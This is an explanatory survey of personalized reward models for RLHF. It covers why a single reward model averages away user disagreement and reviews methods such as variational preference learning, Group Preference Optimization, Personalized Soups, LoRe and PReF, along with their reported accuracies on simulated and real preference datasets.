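# Personalized reward models as an answer to preference diversity

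## Why one reward model fails people who disagree

A personalized reward model scores a chatbot's answer by predicting how much a particular user or group of users will like it. The ordinary reward models used to train chatbots give each answer a single score for everybody. Researchers proposed personalized versions because people want different things from a chatbot (shorter answers or longer ones, blunt advice or careful advice), and a single score can only reflect some people's preferences or a compromise between them.

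### From choices to scores

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The developers then train the policy, the model that produces the answers, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one stage in training today's chatbots, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. In that account, RLHF mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify, which are the things people tend to differ about.

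The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The probability that people choose A depends only on the gap, r_A − r_B. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when the gap is 3. Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. With two answers and plenty of data, if people chose A with frequency p, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

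*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a single decision maker who has a fixed score for each answer but perceives it with random error, independent from answer to answer. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance that this person perceives A as better than B is exactly σ(r_A − r_B). RLHF applies this model of one person to comparisons pooled from many people.

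### Sixty against forty

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has two possible answers: A is direct and B comes with caveats. 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the same split to describe the problem in words. Users are sometimes careless, so each picks their own favorite 95% of the time.

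Suppose 60% of people choose A 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 5% of the time. A then wins 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59% of the pooled comparisons. The fitted score gap is ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36 in A's favor, so a policy that maximizes the score gives A to everyone, including the 40% who would reject it 95% of the time. Fitting each group separately gives gaps of +2.94 and −2.94. The pooled gap implies a weak preference for A, which nobody in this population has.

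Developers usually train the policy to maximize the score while penalizing it for drifting away from the model it started as. In the solution Zeng and colleagues give, the trained policy produces an answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A 59% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore preserves some variety, but that variety doesn't depend on what the user wants. At β = 1, users who want A and users who want B both get B 41% of the time.

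With more than two answers, the majority's favorite may not win either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. Borda count barely reflects how much anyone cares. Their hypothetical example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

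The same thing happens in the illustration if the majority picks A only 90% of the time while the minority picks B 99.9% of the time. The average of everyone's score gaps then favors B by about 1.4, but A still wins 54% of the pooled comparisons.

Sometimes the winner is a compromise. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average reward but narrowly come first by Borda count. The paper also shows that the ranking depends on which alternatives are compared. When Shirali and colleagues reconstructed preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, they could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions just by changing how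 often each option was compared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still inherits the aggregation problem, because it too lacks any "theory of whose preferences count".

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that its labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training data with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers in it. The labelers seem to share much of their taste, but they were about 40 screened contractors following the same written instructions. The 73% agreement rate also doesn't show how much their tastes differ, because it could come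 from labelers with identical tastes who each picked the better answer 84% of the time, or from nearly error-free labelers whose preferences divided them into groups on some prompts.

### Error or disagreement

Two opposed camps can produce the 59%, and so can a uniform population in which each person picks A 59% of the time. One reward model is adequate for the uniform population, because the variation is random error within each person's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for independent errors of this kind, but not for lasting disagreement between people. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

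Asking the same person twice can separate the two cases, while collecting more anonymous data can't. In the uniform population, someone who sees the same pair again and chooses afresh repeats the earlier choice 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). In the divided population, the figure is 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons either the ranking by average reward across types of user or how widely the types differ, but that pairs of choices linked to the same person are enough to estimate how widely they differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers. Such a ranking is also a set of linked choices from one person, so both results indicate that the dataset has to record which choices came from the same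 person.

Evidence from real annotators is mixed on whether their disagreements are more than noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from sources such as vague prompts and response style, rather than simple noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that individual annotators were often inconsistent. They counted how often one person's ratings of two very similar items differed by 15 points or more on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of the pairs differed by that much. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did, although the prompts in those pairs were less similar. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10,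 50 and 100 on three occasions.

These findings are compatible, and the second is a problem for personalization. A model that learns someone's taste from a handful of choices may be learning their mood or an accident of wording. These errors don't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average. Consistency checks also can't catch a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Two people may disagree steadily because one reads "helpful" as informative and the other reads it as emotionally supportive, in which case the remedy is a better question rather than a personal reward. Some methods try to clean the data first. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional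 aggregation did.

### Detecting disagreement without knowing whose it is

One response is to treat the score as uncertain. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. Their method, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for an answer with a distribution of scores. One version of the model outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs probabilities over a fixed set of possible scores. Training works much as before, adjusting the distributions until a score drawn for the chosen answer tends to be higher than one drawn for the rejected answer.

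A statistic called r² then measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, with hidden context accounting for the rest. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness choices alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness choices alone. On the two combined, r² fell to 0.53, so the method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each rater had used.

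Knowing where the conflicts lie can help a reward model avoid preferring harmful answers. The researchers also scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalizes answers that do well on one criterion but fail badly on the other. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). With this scoring, the ladder version did so on 13%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

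Another weakness of the distributions is that pairwise choices cannot determine their scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In the illustration, a mean gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4.4 reproduces the 59%, and so does a gap of 10 with a standard deviation of 44. They address this by adding rough absolute labels that mark answers as good, normal or bad. The r² statistic does not have this problem, because the multiplier cancels out.

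For the 60/40 population, distributional preference learning could at best give wide distributions for A and B, and these would be the same for every user. Because it draws the two scores independently, it also loses the fact that the people who like A are the people who dislike B. Poddar and colleagues' main objection is that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but can't accurately predict the reward for a given person.

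### Putting the user into the reward

Personalized reward models change what goes into the score. The ordinary reward is r(x, y), a function of the prompt x and the answer y. The personalized one is r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and the Bradley-Terry formula now applies one person or one type of person at a time:

P(A preferred to B, for user u) = σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)).

This makes the formula describe a single decision maker again, as it did in its derivation. It doesn't require a separate model for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for instance, writes the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features, which are the same for everyone, and only the weights vary between types of people. The remaining task is to learn about u, which can be done in three main ways.

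The model receives an **identity label**, either a user number or a group such as a demographic category, and learns the preferences associated with it. This is simple where the labels exist, but the model has learned nothing about a new user's number. Using demographic labels requires personal data and treats the members of a group as alike.

A reward model can infer a user's preferences from a few comparisons the user has already made. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each person's comparisons into a reference set, used to infer their preferences, and a target set, which the reward has to predict. Variational preference learning and Group Preference Optimization also work from examples. Very few examples are enough in the illustration, where one choice of B raises the probability that a user belongs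 to the B camp from 40% to 93%, and a second raises it to 99.6%. Real tastes vary along many more dimensions, and real people are less consistent.

Users can state some preferences directly, such as wanting short answers without hedging. Gârbacea notes that these statements can go into the model's input without retraining, but tend to steer surface behavior more than underlying reasoning. Personalized Soups also uses stated preferences, combining models trained for different objectives. But people can't always say what they like, which is a large part of why RLHF asks them to choose between answers.

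The 2022 InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, concluded that no system could fit everyone's preferences at once. It proposed models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, but warned that somebody would still have to choose the groups.

Conditioning on the user serves each person separately but does not reconcile them, and Poddar and colleagues say they do not aim to. This hardly matters for the length of a summary, since two readers can have two summaries. Other cases call for one policy for everybody, because the system may not know who is asking or because a common standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. For these cases, Shirali and colleagues suggest learning the personalized rewards anyway and then averaging them, which at least counts strength of preference and makes the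 weighting explicit. The disagreement remains, however. In the 60/40 illustration, the average gap is 0.60 × 2.94 − 0.40 × 2.94 ≈ +0.59, so everyone gets A again.

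## Inferring a user's or group's reward from a few examples

In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder reads a few of a user's past choices and turns them into the user variable z, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language experiments. A reward model then scores new answers given z. Developers train the two together on choices from many people. They can then add a new user with some of that person's choices and no further training.

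### How variational preference learning works

A pretrained language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For every pair the user has judged, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers. An attention layer merges the results into a mean and a variance for each entry of z. These define the encoder's output, a bell-shaped distribution over z, which should be wide when the choices provide little information about the user. To score a new answer, the model draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the answer's embedding and passes both through another small network. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns differences in score into preference probabilities, as usual.

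Training maximizes

E[log P(choice | z)] − β · KL(q(z | examples) ‖ p(z)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p(z) is a "prior" that is the same for everyone, typically a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each entry. E averages over users, choices and draws of z. The likelihood term, log P, pushes the encoder to put into z whatever helps predict the user's choices. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from the prior. For the standard bell curve it is

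KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each entry of z. It is zero only when the encoder outputs the prior. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorizing the quirks of a few examples. It also keeps users' z values in the region that the prior covers, which matters for the policy: developers train it on values of z drawn from the prior, and supply a real user's z only at deployment.

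The penalty's weight, β, needs careful choice. In the 60/40 illustration, knowing a user's camp raises the average log-probability of a choice from −0.68 to −0.20, a gain of 0.48. But an encoder that identified the camp with certainty would incur an average penalty of at least 0.67. If the model predicts one choice per inferred z, then at β = 1 it does better by ignoring the user. Poddar and colleagues used far smaller weights for language, 0.0001 on one dataset and 0 on the other, so some of their language results come from a version without the penalty.

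### Comparable scores and useful questions

Scores for different users can have very different scales. If a user always picks the same kind of answer, a score gap of 5 predicts those choices with 99.3% probability and a gap of 10 with 99.995%, so both gaps fit the data almost equally well. When developers train one policy for all values of z, users with large scores dominate the training.

Poddar and colleagues fix this by replacing an answer's raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to a sample of alternatives. Suppose one user's scores for three answers are 6, 3 and 0, and another's are 60, 30 and 0. The rescaled scores are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02 for the first user and 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00 for the second. In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to reach different goals, rescaled scores worked better than raw scores or scores normalized in two simpler ways.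 But rescaling discards most of the information about how strongly each user feels. Averaging the rescaled scores over all users would bring back the Borda count.

The encoder's distribution also helps choose what to ask a new user. The method looks for the set of questions whose answers provide the most information about z. A question that everyone answers the same way provides none, while a choice between A and B in the illustration provides the same 0.48 as above. The researchers sample candidate sets of questions, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers, and keep the most informative set. They do this once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. In simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many questions as with random ones. The researchers did not test this on language models.

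### First results on language

Poddar and colleagues simulated the users in their language tests because large datasets of real people with conflicting preferences did not exist. In their Pets dataset, two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. After seeing one to four of a user's choices between cats and dogs, VPL predicted every remaining choice correctly. An ordinary reward model got 63% of the cat-versus-dog comparisons right.

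A harder dataset, UltraFeedback-P, started from existing chatbot answers with separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chose the answer rated higher on one of these qualities. With two types of user, helpfulness and honesty, the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed, about 4,000 per type. In a single training run, VPL built on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, reached 76% accuracy on these pairs, against 47% for the ordinary model. With all four types, the researchers removed only ties and the pairs on which all four agreed. VPL built on the much smaller GPT-2 reached 61% on this version, against 53% for the ordinary model.

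The filtering accounts for much of the 29-point gap. When two equally common types of user disagree about every pair, any single score matches only one of them, so an ordinary model can't do better than 50%. The test shows that the encoder can tell the two types apart, but not how much personalization would improve a chatbot whose users agree about many answers. With only one type of user, both models scored 77%, so adding the encoder didn't lower accuracy in that case.

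The simulated users' preferences were also unusually easy to infer. The encoder always received answers to questions from a fixed pool, with 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama2-7B. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey from which each new user answers two to eight questions, and leave learning from ordinary conversation to future work. They also tested inconsistent answers. VPL still beat the ordinary model when they flipped a quarter of a user's survey answers, but only matched it when they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user.

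### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often stops using z. This failure, called posterior collapse, is known from other models with a similar encoder, but they believe they are the first to report it in preference learning. The encoder's output drifts toward the prior for every user. The reward model then gives nearly the same predictions with a user's z as with random noise, so it effectively learns one reward for everyone.

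They suggest two causes. Preferences over long texts are noisy and hard to compress into z, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, which may be enough to predict most choices without information about the user. Once z stops helping, the encoder can reduce the KL penalty to zero without making the predictions worse.

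Their test for collapse swaps the chosen and rejected answers in every pair of a user's examples, creating an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. A working encoder should give different outputs for the two users. On the Pets data with Llama-3.2-3B, the means in z flipped sign while the variances stayed about the same. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder gave almost identical outputs for both users.

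Kim and Kim turned this observation into a remedy, swap-guided preference learning, with three components:

- An extra training loss pushes the encoder to give opposite means and equal variances for a user and the swapped user. It is ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)), where ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, the primes mark the swapped user, cos measures whether two lists point the same way, and η sets the weight of the variance part.
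- Two further transformations reshape the bell curve into a more flexible distribution, which can have several peaks. Information that reverses under the swap controls how far each transformation shifts z, and information that stays the same controls how much it stretches z.
- Instead of merely sitting next to the answer's embedding, z now rescales and shifts it, so z can have a large effect when it is informative and a small one when it isn't.

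The table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, as Kim and Kim report it. The two-type and four-type rows use their own versions of UltraFeedback-P.

| Base model and data | Ordinary reward model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Pets | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two types | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, four types | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Pets | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100 |
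| Llama-3.1-8B, two types | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four types | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

These figures aren't comparable with Poddar and colleagues'. Kim and Kim's training sets are much larger (about 56,000 examples for two types). Their data also evidently include many pairs on which the two types agree, since an ordinary model could not reach 62% if the types disagreed about every pair. This is closer to real use and leaves less room for personalization to help. The remedy adds about 1 point with two types and 4.5 to 5 points with four.

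Kim and Kim also counted "active units", the share of entries in z that vary noticeably between users. On the four-type data, VPL had none at any KL weight they tried, down to 0.0000003, so lowering the KL penalty does not reliably prevent collapse. On the two-type data, around 90% of the entries were sometimes active, but VPL's accuracy was still about the same as the ordinary model's. So z can vary between users without helping to predict what they choose.

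Which component improves accuracy most depends on the base model. On the four-type data, removing the swap loss lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points with Llama-3.1-8B but by about 3 points with Llama-3.2-3B. Rescaling by z made little difference on clean data, but a difference of about 3 points when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Having fewer examples hurt the method more. With only two to four choices per user instead of up to eight, swap-guided learning scored 58.1% and the ordinary model 56.9%. Many real users would supply no more than four choices.

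*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports another VPL failure, in which the encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated control tasks. The paper also calls this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical failure that halts training. The collapse that Kim and Kim describe is easier to miss because training finishes normally.

### Learning from many groups at once

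*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network that chatbots are built on, to read examples of a group's opinions and predict its other opinions directly, without a user variable. The language model stays unchanged and only supplies embeddings.

Their data came from opinion surveys. Each example joins the embedding of a question and one possible answer, x, to the share of the group that chose this answer, y. In each training step the researchers pick a group at random, show the transformer the group's answers to some questions, and hide the rest. The transformer learns by maximizing

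Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, examples),

where the sum runs over the hidden answers. Repeating this over many groups teaches it how opinions go together, so that it can make predictions for a group it has never seen in a single pass, without further training. Two changes to the standard design suit it to this job. The order of the examples makes no difference, and each prediction depends only on the examples, not on the other predictions.

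The main tests used 500 contentious questions for 22 US demographic groups and 2,554 questions for 14 countries. The researchers trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the others, giving GPO 15 examples per group with one base model and 20 with the other. They scored how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. GPO beat the next best method by an average of 7.1% on the US groups and 8.4% on the countries. For the US groups, the next best method was a language model fine-tuned to infer a group's opinions from examples in its prompt, which took about 4.7 times as long to train. Training a separate reward model on each group's 15 or 20 examples did worse than fine-tuning a language model on them, possibly because the reward model overfitted.

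Giving the transformer a label for the group made its predictions slightly worse. With 80% of the groups used for training, the score fell from 0.946 to 0.926. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such a small network lacks the world knowledge needed to use a label such as "Hindu". Given 12 of each person's 30 answers as examples, GPO also predicted individuals' answers on 15 survey topics better than the alternatives did.

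These were first results, and the surveys made the task easier than personalizing a chatbot. One US respondent can be a woman, a Democrat and a college graduate, so a group left out of the transformer's training could consist largely of people whose answers were in the training data as part of other groups. All the questions were in English, even for the 14 countries. Multiple-choice answers are also short and chosen from fixed options, while a chatbot's answers are long and differ in many ways at once. Zhao and colleagues explain how GPO could learn from comparisons of long answers but did not test this.

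A survey also measures what people think, which isn't necessarily what they want a chatbot to say. Someone who opposes a tax may still want a fair summary of the case for it. A group's average opinion can also hide disagreements within the group, just as a population's average can.

### Results with real users

Later tests on real people's choices between chatbot answers were much less favorable. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on users of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The tests included only users with at least five comparisons and focused on questions where tastes seemed likely to differ. With Llama-3.1-8B, VPL predicted 58% of PRISM choices correctly and GPO 56%, compared with 64% for an ordinary fine-tuned reward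 model. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 55%, 57% and 68% respectively.

That comparison favors the ordinary model, which could learn from the unfiltered datasets because it doesn't need examples from each user. On Chatbot Arena it had about 23,000 training comparisons, while the personalized methods had 23 training users with a median of seven comparisons each. But developers face the same trade-off. Data from people who compared answers once or twice are plentiful, and on this evidence, training an ordinary model on them can work better than training a personalized method on the few people who compared answers often.

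*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* also found VPL slightly behind an ordinary model on PRISM, at 59.2% against 60.1%, and further behind on a dataset of summaries. Its own method, like VPL, represents each user with a distribution, but it describes users by their closeness to a small set of shared taste profiles, so it can draw on data from people with similar tastes when a user has made few choices. It also gives less weight in training to comparisons whose predicted score gap is uncertain. The method reached 61.8% on PRISM, 1.7 points above the ordinary model.

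The small gains could mean that the methods are weak or that these datasets contain little stable personal taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tested how much better a reward fitted to one user predicts that user's choices than a reward fitted to someone else. With another method, on simulated users with built-in differences, the advantage was about 40 percentage points. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, another set of real preferences, it was about zero. The paper notes that this null result can't settle the question, because the method may have missed differences that exist.

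## Mixing rewards by weight, and how the methods compare

Another family of methods describes each user by a short list of weights. Each weight measures how much the user cares about one quality of an answer, such as simplicity or friendliness. Users can state what they want, or a model can estimate the weights from the users' choices.

### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lets users choose qualities from a menu and builds a matching policy by averaging existing ones. The menu had three pairs of opposite preferences for answers: written for an elementary school student or a PhD student, concise or very detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers by one preference at a time, and the researchers trained reward models on its choices. They then trained six policies from the same starting model, one for each preference.

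Suppose a user wants answers that are simple, detailed and friendly. The method averages the parameters of the three matching policies:

θ = w₁θ(simple) + w₂θ(detailed) + w₃θ(friendly), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

Here θ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts. If one of these numbers is 0.9 in the simple policy, 0.3 in the detailed one and 0.6 in the friendly one, weights of one third each give 0.6 in the merged policy. A user who cares mostly about simplicity could set the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which makes the merged number 0.72. The merging happens when the user makes a request and needs no further training.

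The main advantage of Personalized Soups is that it requires less training. With n dimensions and two preferences in each, it needs 2n policies to cover 2ⁿ combinations. That is only slightly fewer policies than combinations with three dimensions (six for eight), but far fewer with ten (20 for 1,024). The paper's main baseline, Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), trains a single policy on every combination, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, the number of combinations rose from 8 to 16. They had to retrain the baseline on all 16, but Personalized Soups needed only two new policies. GPT-4 then preferred the merged policies in 59% of the comparisons that had a winner.

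The main test used 50 prompts and all eight original combinations. Judges compared two answers on each of the three requested qualities, and the answer that won on more of them won the comparison. With GPT-4 as judge, Personalized Soups had the highest average win rate against the other methods, at 55.2%, and the rival scored 52.5%. With 24 human judges, the rival came first, at 58.7% to 55.3% for Personalized Soups. By the human judgments, merging gave up some quality in exchange for using less compute. The researchers also used the same 50 prompts to choose which version of each policy to keep, so the win rates may be somewhat inflated.

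When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer was more helpful in general, ordinary RLHF won. Personalized Soups was about as helpful as the model it started from, whereas RLHF improved on that model.

### Learning the weights from choices

Since people can't always state their preferences, let alone as numbers, two methods from 2025 learn the weights from choices. Both write a user's reward as a weighted sum of components that all users share:

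r(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y).

The components R₁ to R_B score the answer, and only the weights depend on the user. In a hypothetical case with components for simplicity, detail and friendliness, answer A scores 2, 0 and 1, and answer B scores 0, 2 and 1. A user with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 69% probability that this user picks A over B. Swapping the first two weights lowers the probability to 31%.

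*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the components and the training users' weights together, to make those users' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights, which takes few examples because there are few weights to estimate. The components come from the data, so nobody has to list the qualities in advance.

On PRISM, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, against 62.5% for a single reward model and 61.4% for VPL. It did equally well on users absent from training, with fewer than four comparisons from each. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 40 annotators, it reached 66.5% against 63.7%. Gains on simulated users were up to 7 points, but those users' preferences were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, the form LoRe assumes.

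The PRISM result is the largest gain on real choices among the methods covered so far. But beating a single reward model doesn't prove that the weights capture individual taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* uses a stricter test, which compares how well a user's own reward and another user's reward predict that user's choices.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum in a method called PReF, and add a way to choose the questions. After each answer from the user, PReF picks the pair of answers whose outcome it is least able to predict. If d is the difference between two answers' component scores, it looks for the pair with the largest

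dᵀH⁻¹d, where H = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, p is the predicted probability of each choice, and βI is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. H is large in directions that past questions have covered, so a user who has only compared short answers with long ones will next see two answers that differ in some other way, such as formality. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. VPL, by contrast, picks one set of questions in advance for all users.

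Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is unusually direct evidence, because the people who supplied the preferences also judged the results. But no volunteer saw an answer adapted to somebody else's weights, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

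To learn its components, PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs of answers, and in PRISM they don't. The researchers therefore used language models to play the users, and the components they used with the volunteers also came from simulated people. In a simulated comparison with VPL, the two methods were about equal after five answers from a new user (77% and 78% of personalized answers beat the original), but after 20 answers PReF reached 85% and VPL reached 80%.

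Learned weights can also be used to merge policies. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from equal weights and update them with each choice, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then use the resulting weights to merge between 16 and 29 policies, each trained on one quality. After 100 choices per simulated user, the merged policy beat an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories.

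Training a separate policy on the same 100 choices with DPO usually gave better results than merging. The merged policy won only 38%, 8% and 36% of comparisons against the DPO policy on the three tasks. Merging avoids training a policy for every user, but it can only produce mixtures of the policies in the library. Even perfectly estimated weights don't guarantee the right behavior, because averaging the parameters of several policies is not the same as training one policy on the average of their rewards.

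### Learned user embeddings

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, store a separate user variable for every person in the training data, which they call a user embedding. It has a shared part and a personal offset:

zᵢ = z₀ + oᵢ.

The model receives zᵢ in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model. Each recorded choice counts twice in training:

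loss = −α log P(choice | zᵢ) − (1 − α) log P(choice | z₀).

The first term trains the model on this user's preferences, and the second trains z₀ on people's general preferences. A new user gets z₀ until the developers have data on them. In the 60/40 example from the start, z₀ would lean slightly toward the direct answer A, and each user's offset would shift their embedding firmly toward A or B. Li and colleagues also tried building each embedding as a weighted mix of 10 or 100 shared ones, which is similar to the weighted-sum idea.

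They trained policies this way with a version of DPO. In one experiment, they relabeled a dataset of summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The policy wrote long summaries for the seven and returned empty answers to the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty answer is the extreme of "shorter is better" and the training data contained no empty answers. The result also shows a danger of personalization, since a policy can take an inferred taste much further than the user would have wanted.

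On PRISM, the personalized policies beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, even though DPO also received the users' written descriptions of themselves. GPT-4o judged these comparisons by role-playing each user, so the result depends on how well it imitates them.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Most of these papers use different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, ran eight methods on the same three datasets, adapting Li and colleagues' embeddings to a reward model. The datasets differ mainly in how much their users disagree:

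- The Personalized Soups data treat each of the six preferences as a user. On 98% of the pairs, at least 30% of users depart from the majority.
- The Reddit summaries come from five real annotators. A majority vote matches each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time.
- Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each of them an existing reward model. Most agree fairly often, but the majority vote matches one user only 33% of the time.

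The table gives the accuracy of each method, in percent, with the largest training set.

| Method | Personalized Soups data | Reddit summaries | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51 | 65 | 62 |
| One reward model for all users | 49 | 64 | 74 |
| Same, with a user number in the prompt | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 48 | 49 | 51 |
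| VPL | 62 | 64 | 74 |
| GPO | 51 | 59 | 81 |
| Separate reward model per user | 80 | 62 | 86 |
| Li and colleagues' embeddings | 86 | 68 | 88 |

The choice of method matters a lot when users strongly disagree. On the Personalized Soups data, Dong and colleagues report a gap of up to 36% between learned embeddings and a reward model that receives only a user number. On the Reddit summaries, learned embeddings beat the single reward model by just 4 points, and no other method did better than the existing reward model with no further training. Personalization could add little there because the annotators mostly agreed.

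Separate models per user did surprisingly well on both simulated datasets for such a simple approach, but they had plenty of data, with at least 1,000 training comparisons in every run. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with far fewer answers per user and found that separate models needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to perform equally well. Learned embeddings do better when each user gives few answers because the model can apply what it learns from one user to others with similar tastes.

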